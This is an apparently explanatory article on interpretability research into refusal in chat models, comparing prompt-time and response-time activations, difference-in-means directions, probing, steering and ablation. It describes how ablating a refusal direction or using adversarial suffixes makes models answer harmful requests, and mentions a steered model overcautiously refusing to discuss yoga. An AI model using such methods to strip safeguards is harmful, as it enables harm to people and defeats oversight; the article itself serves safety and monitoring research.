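# Prompt-time and response-time activations for locating refusal and safety features in language models

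## Where activations are read in a chat model, and how a direction is found

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages and to decline some of them, such as a request for help with a burglary. It handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or formatting marks. For every token, at every stage of the computation, the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Some patterns in these numbers tend to occur with harmful requests, and others with refusals. Researchers use these patterns to study how refusal works and to build monitors that detect dangerous conversations. To find a pattern, they first have to choose which tokens to examine, such as those in the user's message, the formatting after it or the reply.

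### From the message to the reply

A model turns a message into a reply in two phases, called prefill and decode (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*). During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, often in a single pass. Causal masking lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "How do I make a cake?", the activation at "make" can reflect "How do I make" but not "a cake". During decode, the model produces one token per step, and each new token can draw on the entire prompt and everything generated so far.

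Prompt-time activations are fixed before the model starts its reply. If randomness in how the model picks its words then leads to an unusual reply, the prompt-time activations can't reflect that.

The prefill pass produces the first token of the reply, which is then fed back in as the input to decode (*DUAL-BLADE*, 2026). The model therefore computes its first token from the activation at the last prompt token. The activation at the first response token comes one step later, after that token has been chosen, and is used to predict the second token.

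Each pass runs through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now standard description. Every token has a residual stream, a running sum that starts from a vector for the token itself and to which each layer adds its output. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, and a feed-forward network works on each token separately. In most work on refusal, an activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, which is often used in this literature, has 32 layers, so a prompt of 16 tokens gives 512 activations to choose from, each containing 4,096 numbers.

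*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that start from a masked reply and fill it in over repeated passes, rather than writing from left to right. "Before" and "during" generation mean something different for these models.

### One exchange, token by token

Suppose a user asks a Llama 3 chat model "How do I make a cake?" and the reply begins "To make a cake, you need". Software first wraps the question in a chat template, fixed formatting that marks who is speaking. Slightly simplified, the sequence looks like this:

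| Place | Token | Name of the position |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | a marker that opens a header, the word "user", a marker that closes the header, a blank line | template before the message |
| 5–10 | How, do, I, make, a, cake | instruction tokens |
| 11 | ? | last instruction token |
| 12 | a marker that ends the user's turn | template token, −5 |
| 13 | a marker that opens a header | template token, −4 |
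| 14 | the word "assistant" | template token, −3 |
| 15 | a marker that closes the header | template token, −2 |
| 16 | a blank line | template token, −1 |
| (none here) | in a reasoning model, text generated before the answer | reasoning trace |
| 17 | To | first response token |
| 18 onward | make, a, cake, and so on | later response tokens |

Activations at places 1 to 16 are prompt-time activations, and those from the reasoning trace onward are response-time activations. Below, "template tokens" means only the tokens at places 12 to 16, between the user's text and the first generated token. Papers often number these tokens backwards from the end of the prompt, as in the table.

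Papers use different terms for these token positions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call all the template tokens after the user's text "post-instruction tokens". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, use nearly the same label for only the final one (place 16) and contrast it with the last instruction token (place 11). For reasoning models, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) distinguishes the end of the instruction from the end of the thought, where the reasoning trace stops just before the answer.

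Researchers often use template tokens because they sit at the same distance from the end of the prompt however long the message is, so activations from different prompts line up. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) adds that these tokens carry less of the request's subject matter, and that the model is preparing its first output token there.

Neighbouring template tokens are not interchangeable. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) took directions for 512 concepts from each of the last four template tokens of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many concepts they could bring out in the model's replies. Directions from the marker that opens the header (−4 in the table) worked for 61.3% of concepts on average, and those from the next token, the word "assistant", for 26.6%. The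 opening marker did better than the closing marker for fears (74.5% against 10.3%) but worse for moods (72.5% against 99.0%). None of these concepts was refusal, but the differences are large enough that a result from "the end of the prompt" is hard to interpret without knowing which token it came from.

Researchers can read response activations at a single token or average them over several. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, average over the first 32 response tokens. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted personality directions at three places (the last prompt token, the first generated token, and the mean over all generated tokens) but used only the prompt version in their experiments, because it captures the model's state before generation. *Persona Matters* (2026) had similar options and used the response average, to stay consistent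 with its existing code. Neither choice was based on a comparison of the options.

### Difference in means

The most common way to find a direction needs two groups of examples and a subtraction. Take a set of harmful prompts $D^+$ and a set of harmless prompts $D^-$, run the model on all of them, and record the activation $h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ for each prompt $x$. The difference in means is

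$$r^{(\ell,t)} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(\ell,t)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(\ell,t)}(x).$$

The prompt sets can be small. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind, Chua and colleagues used 300, and Zhong and Li used 450. Each pair of layer and position gives its own vector, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates to choose from. Arditi and colleagues tested which candidate best switched refusal off and on, and called it the refusal direction.

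As a two-dimensional example of the formula, suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The harmful average is (4, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (3, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length one.

**Probing** uses a direction to read activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label, and the simplest kind projects an activation onto a direction and compares the result with a threshold. If a new prompt's activation is (3, 4), its projection onto (1, 0) is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the second coordinate has no effect. The harmful average projects to 4 and the harmless average to 1. With the threshold halfway between them, at 2.5, the probe labels the new prompt harmful.

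**Steering** changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs, $h' = h + \alpha r$. With $\alpha = 1$, the harmless point (1, 3) moves to (4, 3), and the harmless average moves exactly to the harmful average. When Arditi and colleagues added a refusal direction to Gemma 7B's activations, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

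**Ablation** removes a direction by computing $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. This turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Both group averages become (0, 2), so they no longer differ along this direction. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that component. Zero is not a neutral value for the component, since ordinary harmless prompts averaged 1. Siu and colleagues describe a variant, affine concept editing, that adds back the harmless average's component and would give (1, 4).

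Researchers can find a direction at one token position and apply it at others. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction at a single template token but added or removed it at every token, including the generated ones. Successful steering with a direction found in the prompt therefore does not show that the behaviour was determined while the model processed the prompt.

### Reading a trait and changing behaviour

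There is good evidence that the position where a trait can be read most reliably is often not the position that gives the best direction for steering behaviour. Reading reliability matters to a team that builds a monitor, while steering matters to a team that wants to control a model or show that a pattern causes a behaviour.

The four points above show why. In the harmful examples, (3, 1) and (5, 3), the two coordinates rise together, and difference in means ignores that pattern. The Fisher discriminant, a standard alternative, accounts for it by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. For these points the result is proportional to (2, −1). The squared gap between the group averages, divided by the average variance within the groups, is 36 along this direction and 18 along (1, 0), so (2, −1) separates the groups better. It also changes the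 classification of the new prompt, (3, 4), which now scores 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, below the halfway mark of 3, and is classified as harmless.

However, (2, −1) is awkward to use as a steering vector. Adding 1.5 times this vector to the harmless average gives (4, 0.5), which matches the harmful average in the first coordinate but has moved away from it in the second.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They built a continuous range of directions from a Fisher-like one to the difference in means. They compared the directions' steering effects at a fixed amount of disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text, so that a direction could not score better just because it was applied more strongly. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe and the best steering direction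 differed in every model, and the best steering direction was nearer the difference-in-means end. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They used no chat template and read only the last token of each text, so they did not test which token position is best to read.

The best layer for reading a feature can also differ from the best layer for steering it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in models that take text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe for emotion did best at the last of 28 layers. Steering toward joy at that layer raised an outside classifier's joy score by only 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. The paper reports this as a gap of about 26 times, but the comparison is between four layers and one. Steering at a single middle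 layer raised the score by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The last layer does look like a bad place to steer, but it is less clear how much worse it is than a single earlier layer.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers one explanation for why adding a difference in means can have no effect. The activations can contain a concept in a form that does not line up with the directions that govern the model's output.

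No single place to read activations is best for every purpose. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used probes at 28 combinations of token position and layer to predict whether a steering attempt would succeed. The best combination varied with the model, the steering method and the test data.

### Harm, refusal and wording

Even when the position is fixed, it can be unclear what a direction represents. It could be the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse it, or the wording of the refusal. These three vary together in a typical data set, because the model refuses the harmful prompts, usually with a stock phrase, and answers the harmless ones. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts may therefore contain any mixture of the three. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they named their "refusal direction" for what the vector does, and that it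 might represent harm or danger.

A model sometimes mistakenly refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. Harm and refusal don't occur together in these cases, and Zhao and colleagues built their experiments around them.

The wording of a reply doesn't reliably show whether the model refused or whether the content is harmful. Many studies count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", or estimate the chance of refusal from the probability of a typical first token, such as "I". Siu and colleagues point out that "I can do that!" also starts with "I", while "Here's why I cannot help" does not. When Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B for a bomb tutorial after ablation, it gave a recipe of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, with no refusal phrase and nothing harmful in it. Another reply opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content.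 They therefore scored refusal phrases and harmful content separately, and so does *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026).

The same confusion can arise inside the activations, especially at the last template token, just before the model writes its first word. A direction from a late layer there may encode little more than "the next token is *I*". Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for this reason. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example. At layer 28 of Qwen3-1.7B, a probe separated questions the model declined to answer from questions it got wrong. These refusals were about missing knowledge, not safety. When the probe's direction was translated into vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of the word "as", which is how the model usually opens such a refusal. The problem is cruder at response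 tokens, because once the model has written "I'm sorry", a probe can detect the apology itself.

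## Why a trait might show more clearly during generation

There are four reasons to expect a cleaner signal in the response than in the prompt, although a signal in the response may reflect only the wording of an apology. Contrasting responses can share a prompt, averaging over many tokens reduces noise, random sampling decides some outcomes only after the prompt ends, and each generated token influences later ones. Each argument is partly right. The main objection is that a model computes its response from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated, so a clear signal late in a response may only reflect what the model has written.

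### Contrasting responses to the same prompt

Suppose a set of harmful prompts includes "How do I break into a car?" and a set of harmless ones includes "Write a poem about spring". These differ in harm, but also in topic (cars and seasons) and in wording (a question and a command). If an activation is roughly a sum of components, the difference in means between the two sets is

$$r_{\text{prompt}} = \Delta_{\text{topic}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}} + \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{harm}} + \Delta_{\text{refusal}},$$

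where each $\Delta$ is the average difference between the sets in that component. Adding more prompts doesn't help if harmful prompts tend to differ from harmless ones in topic or wording, because those differences don't average out.

Response tokens allow another comparison. Take one prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that refuses it and a response $y^-$ that complies. Write the activation on the response as $h(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$, where $a$ depends only on the prompt, $b$ only on the response, and $c$ on how the two combine. Then

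$$h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-) = b(y^+) - b(y^-) + c(x,y^+) - c(x,y^-).$$

The term $a(x)$ cancels, and with it everything that depends on the prompt alone.

| Component | Harmful minus harmless prompts | Refusal minus compliance, same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, wording and format of the prompt | remains | cancels |
| Harmfulness of the request | remains | cancels |
| Refusal | remains | remains |
| Wording of the reply | partly remains at the last template token | remains |
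| Harmful content in the reply | absent | remains, with a negative sign |

Comparing a refusal with a compliant reply to the same request also cancels out the harmfulness of the request. The comparison therefore isolates refusal well but is a poor way to find out whether a model recognises a harmful request. It introduces a new confound, because only the compliant reply contains harmful details.

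The same cancellation isn't possible with prompt tokens. Two identical prompts give identical activations, so a researcher has to change something in the prompt to get a contrast. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) uses the response design, pairing one prompt with two opposite responses in each example. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares both designs. In one, the researchers appended contrasting answer tokens to the same prompt and read the activations at those tokens. In the other, they put opposite instructions or examples before the question and read the activations at the last prompt token. The resulting vectors differed in direction and in how well they steered, though all had a positive effect on average.

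Some designs cancel only part of the prompt's effect. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes a method for personality traits that asks the same 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other is neutral. The method averages activations over the response tokens for each kind of prompt and subtracts one average from the other. This cancels the effect of the questions but not of the system prompts, which the model can still draw on while it answers.

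Computing a direction over response tokens doesn't solve the problem if the prompts aren't matched. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) computed an "unsafe" direction over response tokens from unsafe and safe examples not matched by prompt. They then split the activation differences into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites vectors as a few active features. In Qwen2.5-7B, the parts included cyberattacks, explosives, human trafficking and a tendency to call the request illegal, which works against compliance. Removing a rejection part from the unsafe direction at layer 13 raised the steered model's score for giving harmful help from 0.057 to 0.352. The gains were much smaller in the other three combinations of model and layer, the largest being from 0.014 to 0.084.

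### Averaging over tokens

A response may contain hundreds of tokens, and averaging them reduces noise. If each of $n$ tokens has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise in any two tokens has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar h) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Suppose two equally common classes have averages 1 apart along some direction, the noise is normal with $\sigma = 2$, and the probe's threshold lies halfway between the averages. The probe's accuracy is then $\Phi(1/(2s))$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the value it uses and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A single token gives $\Phi(0.25)$, or about 60%. Averaging 32 tokens with independent noise reduces $s$ from 2 to about 0.35 and raises accuracy to about 92%.

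Independence is unrealistic because tokens in the same reply share a topic, a tone and a prompt. With a correlation of only $\rho = 0.1$ between tokens, $s$ is 0.72 and accuracy is about 76%. The variance of the average cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$, so accuracy would reach only about 79% however long the reply was.

Indirect evidence suggests that the correlation is large in practice. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, added one of two random vectors to a model's activations while it generated text, then trained a classifier to identify the vector from the finished text. The classifier labelled each token, and a majority vote gave a label for the whole text of up to 512 tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B answering everyday questions, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose from 72% for single tokens to 85% for whole texts. If the errors had been independent,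 a vote among hundreds of tokens would almost never have been wrong.

Averaging also works less well when the trait is present in only part of the response. If only 8 of the 32 tokens carry the class difference, the gap between the averages shrinks to 0.25 and accuracy falls to about 64%, even with independent noise. Averaging just those 8 tokens would give 76%. A response with a refusal in its first sentence, followed by three paragraphs of general advice, could easily have this problem.

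Researchers can also average activations over prompt tokens. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) tested several ways of combining prompt tokens by training predictors on up to 500,000 prompts to forecast the average activation over Qwen3.5-9B's answer. A linear predictor explained 78% of the variance between prompts from the last prompt token and 73% from a plain average of all prompt tokens. A neural network explained 88% with learned weights over the whole prompt and 84% with the last token alone. Pooling the prompt can therefore help, but a plain average can discard useful information.

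### Outcomes that depend on sampling

Chat models usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. The temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. The same prompt, with identical prompt-time activations, can therefore lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in another. If $p$ is the probability that the model refuses a given prompt, the best possible prompt-time predictor predicts the more likely outcome, and its accuracy is the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$ over all prompts.

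If the outcome is certain for half of all prompts and has a 50% chance of going either way for the rest, a prompt-time probe can be at most $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%$ accurate. A response-time probe can exceed this ceiling because its input also reflects which tokens were sampled. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, $p$ is 0 or 1 for every prompt, so the ceiling rises to 100%.

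For ordinary harmful requests, the real ceiling is much higher than 75%. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or complied. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model, but most of those prompts still had one clearly dominant label. Guessing each prompt's most common label would have been right for 93% to 96% of the replies. This slightly overestimates the ceiling because the most common label was taken from the same five replies it was used to predict.

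The limit is much tighter for some topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, with all temperatures pooled, the most common label covered 57% of replies to copyright requests and 99% of replies to self-harm requests, though there were only 15 self-harm prompts. Even under greedy decoding, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences on the hardware and to inconsistent judging. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested temperatures up to 2 and found that at higher temperatures, more of the prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding got at least one real answer in ten samples. Reasoning models can add further variation because they sample a reasoning trace before answering.

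The prompt can contain the odds of each outcome, even though it can't fix the result of a random draw. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) separates properties of a single run from the distribution over reruns for this reason. He and Jiralerspong forecast how widely the answers to each prompt would vary. Their forecasts ranked prompts by this variation well for Qwen3.5-9B (rank correlation 0.83), but the best correlation for Gemma 4 was 0.37. For a team deciding whether to block a request, the odds of a harmful reply may be more useful than the outcome of one run.

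Response length is one of the few traits for which researchers have measured how close a prompt probe comes to the best possible accuracy. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used Llama-3.1-8B to generate ten replies to each of a set of school maths problems. Reply lengths varied by about 35 tokens around the typical length for each prompt, so no prompt-time predictor could have had a much smaller average error. Their linear probe at the last prompt token was off by 42 tokens on average, while guessing the same length every time was off by 59. The probe therefore achieved about 69% of the possible improvement over the constant guess.

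### Feedback from generated tokens

If a reply begins "I'm sorry, but", the model can draw on that phrase when generating every later token, and a refusal becomes the most natural continuation. A small difference in the first token's probabilities can lead to very different replies and activations.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) showed this kind of effect with grammar in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", and forced the next word to be "is" or "are". Small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The two largest, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave the right number much less often after the wrong verb, and after a wrong "is" they tended to write "1", which made the sentence grammatical. All the models could do the arithmetic, so the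 forced word changed an answer that the prompt had fully determined.

A signal might grow along a response because each generated token feeds back into the model's input. In the experiment by Ardoin and colleagues, classification was close to chance at the earliest tokens and nearly as good as the whole-text vote at later ones. This feedback amplifies whatever came first, even an unlikely token sampled by chance, so a strong refusal signal at the twentieth token is weak evidence about why the model began to refuse.

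### What the prompt already determines

A model computes its first response token from the activation at the last prompt token. If its refusals nearly always open with the same phrase, that activation may already show much of the decision to refuse.

The activation at any response token depends only on the prompt and the tokens chosen so far, so feeding a finished reply back through the model in a single pass gives the same activation at each token as generating it did. Merzouk and colleagues rely on this to collect their data. Response activations therefore add information only through the sampled tokens. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines those tokens, so strictly speaking the response adds no information.

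However, a prompt can determine something that no simple probe can read from the prompt's activations. For example, "What is 4,817 × 362?" determines the product, but the activation at the question mark may not contain it in a usable form. If the model writes out the multiplication, the answer becomes easy to read from the response's activations. This is the best remaining argument for using response-time activations under greedy decoding, and it means that whether a probe can read a trait from the prompt is an empirical question.

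Several experiments have found a good deal of readable information about the coming response in prompt activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on these activations under greedy decoding. The probes beat simple baselines at predicting the length of a response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning.

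In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) instructed a model to refuse malicious requests and trained a linear probe at the last prompt token to predict refusal. The probe made a prediction only when it was confident, which was for 83% of requests, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. Since the requests were either malicious or benign, a probe could succeed by recognising malicious wording, even if the activations held no sign of the model's decision. The probes also did slightly worse when the replies were longer.

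Results conflict on whether prompt activations predict that an answer will be correct. Ashok and May report that their probes failed to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and suggest that predicting them would require knowledge the model lacks. *No Answer Needed* found a direction in question activations that predicted correct answers in three model families, including on kinds of knowledge questions that were not in the data used to find it. At least some models' prompt activations therefore do predict correctness, so Ashok and May's failure probably depends on the questions or the probe.

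A prompt probe may also perform poorly because it misses information that the prompt contains. He and Jiralerspong first forecast the answer's average activation from the prompt, then applied a probe trained on real answers to the forecast. For all four groups of unwanted behaviour they tested, including safety failures and deception, probing their neural network's forecasts worked better than training a probe directly on the prompt, though some of the gains were small. The forecasts used only information from the prompt, so the direct probe had missed some of it.

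Being able to forecast a model's answers from prompt activations doesn't show that those activations contain a plan. With 100,000 training prompts, He and Jiralerspong found that prompt activations from Qwen2.5-7B explained 82% of the variance in Gemma 4's average answer activations, compared with 85% for Gemma's own prompt activations. Since Qwen2.5 can't contain Gemma's plans, most of the forecast must come from what the request is about and what kind of answer it calls for. Likewise, Merzouk and colleagues found that simple features of the prompt's text, such as its length and vocabulary, gave about half of their probe's improvement over a constant guess.

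Direct comparisons don't always favour response-time activations. Merzouk and colleagues compared a probe that re-estimates the remaining length at every response token with a countdown from the prompt-time estimate. The re-estimates were clearly better in 13 of 20 combinations of model and data set, about equal in two and worse in five. Dong and colleagues followed two traits through the response and found that probe accuracy started high, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. However, they reused probes they had trained on prompts, so some of the dip could come from those probes fitting response activations poorly.

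In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked models to complete rhyming couplets and trained a separate probe at each position to predict the final word of the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probe at the line break before the second line, which was in the prompt, was more accurate than probes at the generated tokens that followed.

### Cause or record

An activation that predicts refusal may help cause the refusal, or it may record a refusal already under way. A probe can be accurate in either case. The same activation can also do both. After "I'm sorry", for example, it records the apology and helps produce the rest of the refusal, but it did not help cause the apology.

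The steering experiment by Ardoin and colleagues gives a clear example of activations as a record of the text. They had a model write texts while steering it with one of two random vectors, then fed the texts to an unsteered copy of the model. The copy's activations leaned towards the vector behind each text, and this similarity alone identified the right vector for 85% of texts. The copy had only read the texts, so its activations could not have caused them. When another program had paraphrased the texts, the figure was still 78%.

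Individual words can also produce sudden changes that look like decisions. In Qwen3-4B, Merzouk and colleagues found that a probe's estimate of remaining length jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", but barely moved at comparable tokens. The model may have just computed that more work was needed, but the experiment couldn't rule out that the probe simply gives a high score to the word "Wait". The same doubt applies to a refusal probe that jumps at "sorry".

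Probes can also read information from prompt-time activations that has little effect on the response. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break after a poem's first line with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes had read the coming rhyme at the same position. Those two models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

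Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on the story animals that Dong and colleagues had studied. Their probe could predict the animal from the last prompt token, particularly in Llama-3-8B. They then replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of the new stories, and most stories kept the original animal. The last prompt token therefore had little effect on the choice, although the model could still have drawn on the rest of the prompt.

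For this reason, recent work requires more than a successful probe as evidence of planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires an internal feature that represents a future word and whose removal stops that word from appearing. Hanna and Ameisen also require the feature to shape the words that lead up to the future word. Qwen-3 14B met this standard in a simple case. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant", which made it more likely to write "an" than "a". Planning before the first word is therefore possible, but the causal evidence so far covers articles, verbs and rhymes, not refusals.

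### Observations that would separate the two accounts

The choice to refuse may form during generation, with response activations contributing to it. Alternatively, the prompt may largely determine the choice before generation begins, and response activations may only reflect the result. Several observations would favour one explanation over the other.

When a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, the timing of the signal helps show what the signal reflects. Two replies to the same prompt have identical activations until their words diverge. If the signal predicts which replies will be refusals after that point but before any refusing words appear, and does so better than the prompt alone would allow, it reflects more than the wording of the refusal. If it appears only with words like "sorry" or "cannot", the simpler explanation is that it reflects those words.

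A researcher can also write the start of the model's reply, for example by opening the reply to a harmless question with an apology. The signal is responding to the apology if it reaches its usual refusal level even though the model goes on to answer the question. If it instead stays low whenever the model is about to return to answering, it reflects something beyond the opening words.

Another test is to feed the same replies to a different model. If its activations separate refusals from answers as well as the original model's do, the words alone can explain the signal.

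Comparing greedy with random decoding would show how much of any response-time advantage comes from random sampling. Any advantage that remains under greedy decoding must come from noise reduction, from information that is easier to read after further computation, or from the wording of the reply.

The most direct test is to remove the refusal direction at only some token positions, whereas Arditi and colleagues intervened at every token. If removing it only after the first few response tokens turns refusals into answers, the response activations help sustain the refusal. If that has no effect, but removing the direction from the prompt tokens alone prevents the refusal from starting, the prompt activations largely determine the refusal before generation begins.

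## Experiments on the end of the prompt

The best-known experiments on refusal examined activations at the template tokens that end the prompt, and found directions there that switch refusal on and off. Later experiments found that activations at the last token of the user's text mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. How cleanly the two signals separate depends on the model and the layer.

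### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their harmful prompts came from published collections and included requests for computer viruses and phishing schemes. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for everyday tasks such as writing a Memorial Day speech.

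The researchers chose among the candidate directions from different layers and template tokens by testing their effect on behaviour, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that were not used to compute the directions. They looked for a direction whose removal made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests and whose addition made it likely to refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction also had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged.

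To compare candidate directions, Arditi and colleagues measured the probability of a typical first token of a refusal instead of generating whole replies. This is fast, but it favours directions that control the first word of the reply. All the candidates came from template tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether response tokens would give a better direction. They describe their result as proof that such a direction exists and leave the best way of finding one to later work.

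They then tested the chosen direction on full replies in two ways:

- **Removal.** The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed at every layer and token, refusals fell sharply, and a separate safety classifier judged many of the replies unsafe. The models' refusals therefore depended on this component.
- **Addition.** The models normally answered 100 harmless requests. When the researchers added the direction at a single layer, the models refused them. The component was therefore enough to produce refusal without a harmful request.

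There was little sign that removal stopped refusals by damaging the models in general. In the largest model of each family, removal changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school maths by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

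The direction didn't account for all refusal in every model. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 80% without a system prompt, but to only 23% with its default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B the figures were 75% and 79%, and giving the Qwen models Llama-2's system prompt made no significant difference. One possible explanation is that Llama-2 can follow a written instruction to refuse without this direction.

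### How the signal reaches the last token

The harmful words are in the request, so information about them has to move from there to the template tokens. Arditi and colleagues traced this movement in their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, using an adversarial suffix, which is a string of text that prevents refusal when it follows a harmful request. An optimisation program finds the string, which is usually meaningless to a human reader.

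One experiment compared three versions of 128 harmful requests: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. It measured how closely the activation at the last prompt token aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

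Next they looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and picked the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token. These heads normally take information mostly from the tokens of the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, they took it from the suffix instead and contributed less to the refusal direction, even though the request itself was unchanged. The analysis covers one suffix in one small model, so other attacks may work differently.

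*What Drives Representation Steering?* reports experiments that steered three newer models with a refusal direction while holding every attention head's pattern (which tokens it draws on and how strongly) at its unsteered value. Holding the patterns fixed reduced the steering effect by only 8.83%, so adding the direction works largely without redirecting attention. Together, the two results suggest that steering directly supplies what the heads would otherwise have gathered from the request.

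The suffix experiment is better evidence than steering of when refusal forms, because it measured a signal the model produced by itself before the first response token.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by collecting four groups of prompts: harmful and harmless prompts that a model refused, and harmful and harmless prompts that it accepted. The prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around refusals).

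They had noticed that Llama 2 may stop refusing a harmful request if the template tokens after it are missing. The last instruction token can already attend to the entire request, so the harmful content alone was evidently not enough to cause refusal, and they suspected that refusal forms at the template tokens. Another possible explanation is that chat models are rarely trained on prompts without their template, so the unfamiliar format alone might weaken their refusals.

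To test the idea, they compared activations at the last instruction token and the last template token. At each position, the refused harmful prompts and the accepted harmless prompts formed two reference clusters. They then checked which cluster the accepted harmful prompts fell closer to, and did the same for the refused harmless prompts.

| Group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
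|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The prompts grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token, regardless of what the model went on to do, but by the model's behaviour at the last template token.

Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the second result. The model may have misclassified these prompts, so that a harmful request it accepted sits among the harmless ones. In that case, the last template token would still encode harmfulness, but with errors. The clusters alone can't rule this out. However, the classification would have to change between the end of the request and the end of the template, since the same prompts grouped correctly a few tokens earlier.

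The researchers also examined every template token and the three tokens before the template, averaging over the middle layers. Both mismatched groups fell on the correct side in all the models only at the last instruction token. This makes sense because activations at earlier tokens can't reflect the full request, and those at later tokens may already reflect the upcoming reply. A researcher looking for a harmfulness feature could therefore miss it by reading activations just one token later.

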